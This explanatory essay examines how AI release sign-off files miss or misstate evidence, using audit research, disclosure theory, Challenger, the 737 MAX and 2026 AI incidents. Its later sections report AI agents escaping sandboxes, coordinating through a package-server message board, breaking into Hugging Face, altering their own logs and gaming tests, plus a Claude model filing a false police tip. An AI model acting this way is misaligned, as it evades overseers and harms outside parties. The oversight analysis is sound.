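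The PCAOB's explanations for the smaller improvement in 2024 included more in-person work, better training for junior staff and closer supervision. In October 2026, its chairman said the organisation was still working to identify the causes of the 2025 improvement. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall reflects better auditing. An AI company that grades its own sign-off files would face the same doubt if its error rate suddenly dropped. It could reduce that doubt by having someone regrade a few old files under the current standard.

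### The complaint about paperwork

Companies have long complained that tests of this kind add paperwork without improving the accounts. In May 2015, the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the PCAOB that inspections were leading auditors to demand more and more documentation, particularly of management reviews, without a matching benefit. The complaint is plausible because an inspector can easily see that a form is missing but has much more trouble seeing whether a manager thought hard about the figures, which gives firms a reason to produce forms.

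The PCAOB says its rules do not require this. An auditor need not test every control, or test two controls that do the same job, and the standard is meant to prevent unnecessary procedures. On this view, a firm can do a lot of testing but too little on the main risks. In the 2013 alert, PCAOB staff traced some of the failures to firms that had concentrated on management reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the main risks.

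Both sides could be right, because inspections measure whether auditors did the required work and provide little evidence of how many errors that work caught or what it cost. Some firms have reduced the cost by keeping a central list of the reports used in an audit, with the system each one comes from, how the team tested it and the result. An AI company could do this for the software that produces its evaluation tables. Engineers would test the software thoroughly once, and again after each change, instead of rechecking every table from scratch. They would still need to look for missing runs before each release.

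### Why silence should count as bad news

One economic theory implies that much of this checking would be unnecessary, because a sensible reader could work out what a company was hiding. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may gain nothing by keeping quiet.

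Suppose a safety team has a test result from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with each result equally likely. The team wants the signer to think well of the model, and it can show the result or leave it out but cannot falsify it. If the signer treats a missing result as average, she assumes a 3, so teams with a 4 or 5 will show theirs. A missing result can then only be a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so teams with a 3 have a reason to show theirs too. That lowers the average of the remaining results to 1.5, and teams with a 2 also show theirs. Only teams with a 1 still leave their result out, so the signer can infer that a missing result is a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

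A signer can infer bad news from a team's silence only if she knows that the team has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses what happens when she does not know. For example, five of ten teams might never have run the test, while the other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the teams that scored 1 and 2 say nothing, seven teams are silent. Assuming the five untested models would also average 3, the average for a silent team is (15 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, or about 2.6. A team that scored 2 therefore looks better by keeping quiet, and the signer cannot distinguish it from a team that had nothing to report.

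A list of runs from the compute scheduler can fix this by showing the signer that the test took place, so the team can't hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test. The list is useful even if the auditor doesn't recover the score, because a signer who knows the team is withholding a result has good reason to assume the worst.

### What people do with missing information

The theory also requires the signer to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game almost identical to the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or send nothing. The other player then guessed it. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second earned more for more accurate ones.

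Senders usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. If both players had followed the theory, senders would have hidden at most the 1s, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they got no report. Receivers understood that silence was a bad sign but not how bad, so on average they guessed too high. Senders predicted this fairly well, so hiding low numbers was a sound decision given how trusting the receivers were.

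Receivers did better when they repeatedly learned the secret number after guessing. Release committees rarely get such feedback. A model may go into use without any visible disaster, and the committee will probably never find out whether a missing test would have changed its decision. Major releases are several months apart, so even a committee that did find out would learn slowly.

In that game, the receiver could see that a report was missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied a harder situation, in which people receive some evidence and have to remember that there is more. Participants estimated the average of a set of numbers. After their first guess, a computer showed them the numbers that supported it and withheld the rest. Participants knew this rule, so they had enough information to correct for the missing numbers.

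Suppose the numbers are 70, 90, 110 and 130, which average 100. Someone who sees only 110 and 130 should realise that the hidden numbers are low. If she averages only the two she can see, she gets 120. Many of Enke's participants made this mistake. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many of them never thought of the hidden numbers, and that the mistake was more common when the problem was more complicated.

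A reader of a sign-off file is more likely to think of a missing test if the file has a row for every planned test, marked "no result" where there is none, than if the row is left out. On Enke's evidence, a general warning to the committee that "not all results are included" may do little good, particularly when the file is long.

Neither experiment involved experts making a decision that could harm people. Members of a release committee have more at stake and know more than the participants did, and they can question the testers. But they also have much more to read, and they trust the colleagues who prepared it. Both factors could make them less likely to wonder what is missing.

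Experiments suggest that experience does not fully protect professional auditors from relying on what a company tells them. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008), auditors judged how serious a control problem was, and their judgements moved towards the rating they were told management had given it. This supports the earlier suggestion that a specialist should rate red-team findings again without seeing anyone else's ratings.

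Auditors may also have little to gain from asking awkward questions. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues had supervisors evaluate an auditor who had done extra work to follow up a suspicious inconsistency. The supervisors rated the auditor lower if that work found no error, even though the decision to investigate had been just as reasonable. An engineer who delays a release for three days to look for missing runs, and finds none, may be judged the same way. A company that wants the check done should praise people for doing it, whether or not they find anything.

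These experiments test how auditors use a company's opinions and how supervisors judge them, but not whether an auditor notices that a client's report is incomplete, which is the skill that matters most here.

### A software auditor looks for swapped answers

Software might avoid some of these human weaknesses, but it can check only the information it can access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much difference access makes. In one experiment, a dishonest developer receives an auditor's question, runs the model on a different question and passes off the result as the answer. The auditor has to detect the swap.

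The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, models that each took five numbers and answered yes or no. For every question, they recorded the honest answer and created a swapped one. The swapped answer came from the most similar question on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so that it wouldn't look unusual. They then trained a separate neural network, called a probe, to tell honest answers from swapped ones, and tested it on about 240 classifiers not used in its training.

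They varied three resources: access to the classifier, data, and computing power. Access started with the yes-or-no answer alone, then added the raw score behind it, and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the calculation. Data ranged from 1 to 1,400 questions per classifier, and computing power ranged from a probe with 500 adjustable numbers to one with 100,000.

The measure of success is the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a random swapped answer than to a random honest one. That chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The table adds up the average gains that Goyal and colleagues report at each level of access.

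| What the probe can see | Gain | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the yes or no | | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Given only the final answer, the probe did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had, because a yes looks the same whichever question produced it. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the question and keeps details that later layers lose. More questions helped up to about 100 per classifier, and more computing power rarely made much difference beyond the smallest probe sizes.

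A score of 0.69 is still modest. If the probe's suspicion ratings for honest and swapped answers follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor who sets the probe to flag 5 per cent of honest answers by mistake will catch only about 17 per cent of the swapped ones. In a set of 1,000 answers with 10 swaps, the probe would flag about 50 honest answers and two swapped ones. The 0.69 is an average that includes probes with very little data, so the best probes would do better.

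In a second experiment, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More questions and a larger probe reduced the probe's error much more than access to hidden layers did. The difference between the groups is visible in the answers themselves, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. But if she wants to know where an answer came from, more answers of the same kind may not help at all.

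### How far the result carries over

An auditor with an evaluation summary is in a similar position to the probe given only a yes or no. If someone has put an older checkpoint's score of 14 per cent under the new model's name, the figure looks no different from a correct one. A run log that names the checkpoint might reveal the swap, because it is closer to the event that produced the score. The experiment therefore supports working back to the earliest record available, but only by analogy, since nobody in it examined a log or a safety report.

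The probe was also trained on thousands of examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or swapped. A real auditor would lack such examples, because AI companies have no collection of proven false entries in safety files. A developer who knew how the probe worked could choose swaps it had not been trained to detect. The dishonest developer in the experiment never tried to fake the hidden layers.

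In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four large language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. On lies in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. More access or data sometimes made the results on new kinds of lie worse, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the lies in their training.

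A company that installs such a detector should therefore test it on tricks that were not in its training data, and should not treat a lack of alarms as proof that a record is honest. The detector also needs an answer to inspect, so it cannot flag a run that someone left out of the file.

Where the detector works, access to hidden layers and additional transcripts can partly replace each other. On familiar lies, the probes scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A developer that wants to protect its model's internals could therefore give an auditor many more transcripts instead, with little loss in detection on this task. For the swapped answers, more data did not make up for seeing only the final yes or no.

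### What a direct test would need

The inspections, the experiments on people and the experiments on software all show that someone who receives only a finished product has difficulty noticing that part of it is missing or false. Auditors often fail to check the information behind it, ordinary readers don't allow enough for what they can't see, and a probe with only the final answer lacks the information to detect a problem.

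None of this research measures whether testing a sign-off file leads to better release decisions. Inspectors record whether auditors did a test, and the experiments measure guesses about numbers or single answers. The tests might catch few serious problems in practice, or committees might approve the models even when the tests catch many.

A company could find out by planting faults in copies of old sign-off files. One copy might omit a high-scoring run from the summary, and another might list a critical finding as moderate. Some copies should have no planted faults, to show how often auditors raise false alarms. The company would give half the auditors only the file, and the other half the file and access to the scheduler, the original findings and the tickets. A committee that didn't know about the planted faults would then decide on each release using what the auditors told it.

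If auditors with only the file caught 20 per cent of the planted faults and those with the records caught 50 per cent, such a trial would usually detect the difference with about 40 faulty files in each group. No company has that many major releases, but staff could make several copies of each old file, plant a different fault in each copy, and give each auditor only one version. They should also record the hours each auditor spent, since the complaint about paperwork can't be settled without knowing how many hours it takes to find each fault.

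## Cases in which decision-makers had an incomplete or outdated record

Without a trial of that kind, the closest substitute is to look at real decisions that went wrong and ask what information the decision-makers had. Official investigators examined two of the cases below, a space shuttle launch and the certification of an airliner. The rest are from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders know about them mostly from the companies' own reports.

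### Advice that Challenger's launch officials never saw

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its boosters, where rubber seals failed to close properly in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA in writing not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

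The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the first recommendation, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed launching. They also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal restriction on shuttle launches because of the seals and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission chaired by William Rogers thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts (*Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986).

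An official could have found the problem by asking Thiokol directly for every recommendation it had made about the launch, much as an auditor asks a red-team firm to list all its findings. Checking Thiokol's signed recommendation would not have revealed the problem, because the document was genuine.

The engineers' own evidence was incomplete too. They and NASA compared only the flights on which seals had been damaged. Damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The numbers on the engineers' charts could all have been right, but the charts didn't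 cover all the flights.

### A safety assessment of an earlier design

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

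Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents describing this change, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The aircraft entered service in 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

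The FAA's assessment could have been complete and accurate for the original design and still useless for judging the aircraft Boeing sold. To find the gap, someone would have had to check the assessment against Boeing's list of later design changes. Asking the FAA's test pilots whether the assessment matched the aircraft they had flown might also have been enough. An AI company is in a similar position if it tests a model with a short time limit and few tools, then releases it with more time and more tools.

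Even a current document might not have prevented the crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction quickly and correctly, but had not tested how they would cope with the many other alerts that the same faulty sensor could set off. If Boeing had updated the figure but kept the assumption, the FAA might still have approved the design.

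### A setting that switched off Anthropic's filters and its log

The filtering failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, described earlier, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use stopped the filters from blocking dangerous biological content and from logging what they would have blocked. According to the August 2026 risk report, as quoted by The Next Web, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

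About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers it considers. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

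Anthropic published its first regular risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. The report described how the company monitored its own staff's use of its coding tool, reviewed changes to its code and received reports from external users. Nobody thought of contractors, perhaps because they are neither staff nor ordinary customers. An author who had thought of them and looked for flagged conversations from their platforms would still have found none, and could not have told from the empty log whether nobody had asked a dangerous question or the logging was off.

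An auditor could have told these two situations apart most easily by sending a harmless test message that should trigger the filter, then looking for it in the log. She could also have compared the number of messages each platform sent to the models with the number the filters checked. The contractor platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the difference would have been hard to miss. But she would first have had to know that the platforms existed. To find them, she would have needed to use account records and payments to vendors to list everyone who could reach a model, because the safety team's own list might have had the same gap as its report.

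The lack of flagged conversations was suspicious because some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous questions. In the later search, a model found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, or about 109 a month. Even if the filters had flagged only a tenth as many, the log would have contained about 11 a month.

### What Anthropic's later search could establish

Anthropic could run that search because it still had the raw transcripts. Its staff read about 8 per cent of those the model, Claude Sonnet 5, had flagged.

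| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number that staff are reported to have read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 0 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Starting with the 62 made sense because nobody had an obvious reason to be asking those questions. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that The Next Web describes as potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

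The 30 red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence, since as many as 34 of the 378 could be concerning even if all 30 in the sample were clean. A red-teaming job would also have given a contractor a good cover story for seeking dangerous information, so this group deserved a closer look. A small team could have read all 378.

A bigger uncertainty is how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Random sampling can't settle this. If the model had missed 100 dangerous exchanges among the 133 million, staff who read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A better test would be to give the model conversations already known to be dangerous and count how many it flags.

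Anthropic also revised an earlier rating: in February it had rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low", but in August it said the risk in February had been "low". Anyone who relied on the February rating therefore relied on one that the company no longer stands behind. This would not have changed the decision of a committee willing to approve a release at "low", but it could have changed a decision that depended on the risk being "very low".

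The same August report contains another change from "very low" to "low", for misalignment, which is easy to confuse with this one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) explains that Anthropic made that change because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The biology correction was made because of a specific fact that was already true in February but had been missed in the earlier report.

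According to The Next Web, the discovery led Anthropic to think it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. That reasoning is sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a company's monitoring is good, with hidden gaps on 1 per cent of the routes to its models, and a 10 per cent chance that it is patchy, with gaps on 10 per cent. She examines one route and finds a gap. Patchy monitoring is ten times as likely to produce that result, so she should raise her estimate of the chance that monitoring is patchy to about 53 per cent, and of the chance that the next route has a gap from 1.9 to 5.7 per cent. Fixing the first gap doesn't lower these estimates, so the company has to examine the other routes too.

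A second failure on the same platforms supports Anthropic's concern. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they had no permission to use. One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access to the model within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the path had been open for several weeks.

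### A search that missed an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Staff found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which staff believed Claude could have got online.

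The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which periods, models and types of evaluation this search had covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been only three incidents. An auditor would ask the same questions about a population. There had been a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering records for METR.

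The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. Neither the people who approved that release nor those who wrote the February risk report could have known about the incident, but someone could have found the underlying mistake at the time by checking the supposedly sealed test environment's network records for connections to outside addresses. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so a good first step for an auditor in July would have been to compare a complete list of that partner's evaluations with the list of transcripts the agents had searched.

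Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four is too few to rule out that the search misses about half of all incidents. If the search has the same chance r of catching each incident, the chance of catching all four is r⁴, which is still 5 per cent when r is 0.47. The evidence is weaker still if staff designed the search with these four incidents in mind. An incident that left no web address or similar trace in its transcript could also have been filtered out before Claude saw it.

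This uncertainty affects the August risk report's claim that Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. That experience is useful only if the company would have noticed a problem. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice models breaking into real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, and asks whether it can be sure of noticing next time. Because of this objection, the lack of observed misalignment should count for less until someone has tested how reliably the company detects problems. The objection doesn't refute the claim, though, because models that were misaligned across the board would probably leave many more traces than four isolated incidents.

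### Warnings that OpenAI's leaders did not connect

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to be in a sealed environment, but they got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them solve the test.

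Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In May, agents in separate training runs had begun using the package server as a message board, where they asked one another for files they couldn't reach and replied to the requests they found. By 26 May some agents had also used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. A technical report OpenAI later published shows what different groups of staff knew.

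| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the server in unintended ways |
| 27 June | Security staff traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
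| 5–6 July | After the server crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline and fixed the known flaws |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | | Agents found a new way to leave messages and got onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

The important decision was to restart the evaluations on 7 July. By then staff had a list of repairs and a clear account of how agents had taken over one server. But the message board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", even though one team had seen the board in May and responders had investigated it in June.

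Rechecking the repairs would have shown only that staff had closed the flaws they knew about. To find what was missing from the record, someone had to search every ticket, alert and staff message about the package server since its installation, or at least since the spring. That search should have found the June investigation, which concerned the same server and the same evaluation. A reader of both accounts would have seen that agents in separate tests were cooperating, and could have asked whether the repairs would stop them. As it was, the agents had a replacement message board within a day of the restart.

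The wording of the June record may have made this harder. A ticket about a network scan describes a security problem, and someone who searches only for model misbehaviour could miss it. OpenAI is now reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing, separately from its plans to improve security.

OpenAI also learned of the breach late. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the package server, but staff did not at first connect the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, about a week after the breach ended, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account.

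OpenAI then told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's server. This worked much like an auditor's confirmation. Each company held records that the other lacked, and the matching details showed that both were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI might have asked the question on 17 July if it had searched its test environment's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. Some results would have been innocent, because researchers use the site for ordinary work, but a sealed cybersecurity test had no reason to connect to it.

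Agents altered some of their own records, so investigators could not assume every log was accurate. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour.

The breach would also have affected any sign-off file that used these tests, because some scores may have reflected searching rather than hacking. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to customers with more safeguards. Staff who had used its ExploitGym results to decide on those safeguards would have needed to check whether those results included affected runs.

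### How long an incident can stay out of the file

A company that eventually finds all its incidents may still find some too late for a particular decision. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*) that the police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

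Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four types of unintended action, but does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic considers all four much less serious than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world effects. The delay still matters to someone signing off on a release, because a file prepared in August would probably not have mentioned the tip, even if the people who prepared it were honest and thorough.

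An auditor could not have discovered the tip by writing to outside organisations, because she would have had no reason to choose the Philadelphia police. She would have had to use the company's network records to list every time a model sent data to an outside website, then check a sample. If staff ran this check weekly, the longest delay for this kind of incident would be closer to a week than to two months.

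The delays in this section's AI cases vary widely.

| Event | When it began | Time before the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Claude sends the false police tip | July 2026 | Up to about 2 months |
| Claude incident mentioned in a letter from Rep. Casar | April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Incident with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | About 7 months |
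| Filters off on Anthropic's contractor platforms | May 2025 | About 11 months, if staff fixed the problem as soon as they found it |

Insurers set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. A signer can make a similar allowance for undiscovered incidents. If incidents happen at a steady rate of λ a month, and the company takes W months on average to discover one, then about λ × W incidents are undiscovered at any moment. This formula is known in queueing theory as Little's law.

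The invented company in the earlier example logged 60 incidents in six months, or 10 a month. If the company takes two months on average to discover an incident, about 20 will be undiscovered on the day the committee meets. Cutting the average delay to one week would reduce that to two or three. Moving the file's evidence cutoff closer to the meeting would not add these incidents to the file, because nobody has logged them yet.

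The estimate is likely to be too low. A company can measure the delay only for incidents it has found, and the ones that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the average. In July, Anthropic could have included the three-month delay for the April incident in the average, but it didn't yet know about the seven-month one. The auditor should look at the longest delays as well as the average, and update both whenever an old incident is discovered.

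### Learning only from the failures

Every case in this section was included because something went wrong. People who study accidents risk repeating the mistake of the Challenger engineers, who looked only at flights with damaged seals. Many committees have presumably approved launches, aircraft and models using incomplete files without any harm, and nobody has investigated those decisions. Some committees have probably made bad decisions with complete files. Without knowing how common each situation is, nobody can say how much an incomplete file raises the chance of a disaster.

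To judge fairly the advice on 27 June not to stop OpenAI's test, an investigator would need to read the other alerts security staff received and check whether this one looked different at the time. The advice looks poor now, but if staff receive 200 similar alerts a year and 199 turn out to be harmless, stopping a test every time would mean 199 unnecessary interruptions, and they might reasonably have decided against it.

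It is hard to judge a decision only by the record available at the time when you know what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told how the event had ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. OpenAI also allows for hindsight in its own account, saying that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight".

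Better information might not have changed the decisions. The Rogers Commission believed that it would have stopped the Challenger launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of the usual account. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal, through reviews that followed the organisation's rules. If she is right, senior officials who had seen the engineers' objections might have treated them as one more acceptable risk. Her explanation also fits OpenAI's decision on 27 June better than a lack of information does, since the responders knew about the message board and the test continued.

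The AI cases are also biased because the public hears mostly from companies that choose to publish. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had released anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards, but rivals may have had just as many failures. Even Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the August report, and Claude criticised that choice when it reviewed the draft.

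A company can avoid most of these problems in its own research by choosing past sign-offs at random, including ones that nobody has complained about. Auditors would compare each file with the records that existed on the day of the decision, without knowing how the release turned out. If six of 20 files omitted a serious finding, the company could estimate how often its committees decide on incomplete information, which it could not do from accident reports.

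## What outside reviewers of AI companies were able to check

Outside reviewers have less reason than a company to hide a bad finding, but they depend on the company for their evidence. A review's value depends on what evidence the reviewer received, who chose that evidence, whether the reviewer could draw from the full record, and who controlled publication. METR usually discloses enough about its working terms for readers to judge the value of its reviews.

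### A written checklist and one interview

In autumn 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic selected and supplied the full risk report, the redacted version, a draft critique by its Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR chose the follow-up questions, which appear in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

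METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny in writing. One was that no training had silently reduced a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 earlier that year.

Financial auditors collect a letter of the same kind, in which managers state that they have handed over all the relevant records. Under the PCAOB's rules, the letter counts as evidence but cannot replace testing. It still has some value because someone has to take responsibility for each statement.

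Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Because Anthropic's own staff did the investigation, METR could not tell whether they had found everything.

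METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, because if one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, an employee chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of not knowing. METR also acknowledged that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

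### Whether the redactions were fair

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to withhold. METR judged them by four criteria and used the same four in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | What METR asked | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much is missing, and of what kind? | Fairly small technical passages, each marked in the text | Five passages, each with a footnote |
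| Justification | Are the company's stated reasons sound? | Yes | Mostly, though METR would have reworded one label |
| Balance | Does the need for secrecy outweigh the public's interest? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Only details about the scale of training and differences between models affected METR's assessment | It had little influence on METR's conclusions |

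These criteria work well for text cut from a finished document, but they don't cover facts that were never in it. In March, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers contained information that was not in the risk report. METR did not review whether leaving that information out was appropriate.

One of those answers concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments. Anthropic staff did a basic check of those and found nothing that looked worse than the rest, which reassured METR. Readers of a redacted report can see where text has been removed, but they would not have known to ask about this gap in the scan.

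Anthropic could also have vetoed the March review. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training. Anthropic had revised its risk report after reading METR's first draft, so METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both is useful because a reader who saw only the later review would not know what the report said before anyone challenged it.

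### Mistakes in the figures

The risk report for Opus 4.6 relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this result with the system card, which showed that three employees had originally thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

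The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the report somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five. An auditor would want to see the original answers and the follow-up messages, and would ask whether anyone had also followed up with the 11 who gave the more reassuring answer. Rechecking only the worrying answers can bias the result toward reassurance, as can excluding an evaluation run only when its score is high.

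Even 16 uncontested answers would have been weak evidence. If 16 randomly chosen employees all said no, reviewers could use the earlier formula for monitoring alerts to rule out a share of dissenters above about 17 per cent, but not a smaller share.

In May 2026 METR was more critical of one section of a different document, Anthropic's February risk report. That section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a survey as negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

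METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the February evidence. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but anyone who approved a decision based on that section would have been relying partly on luck.

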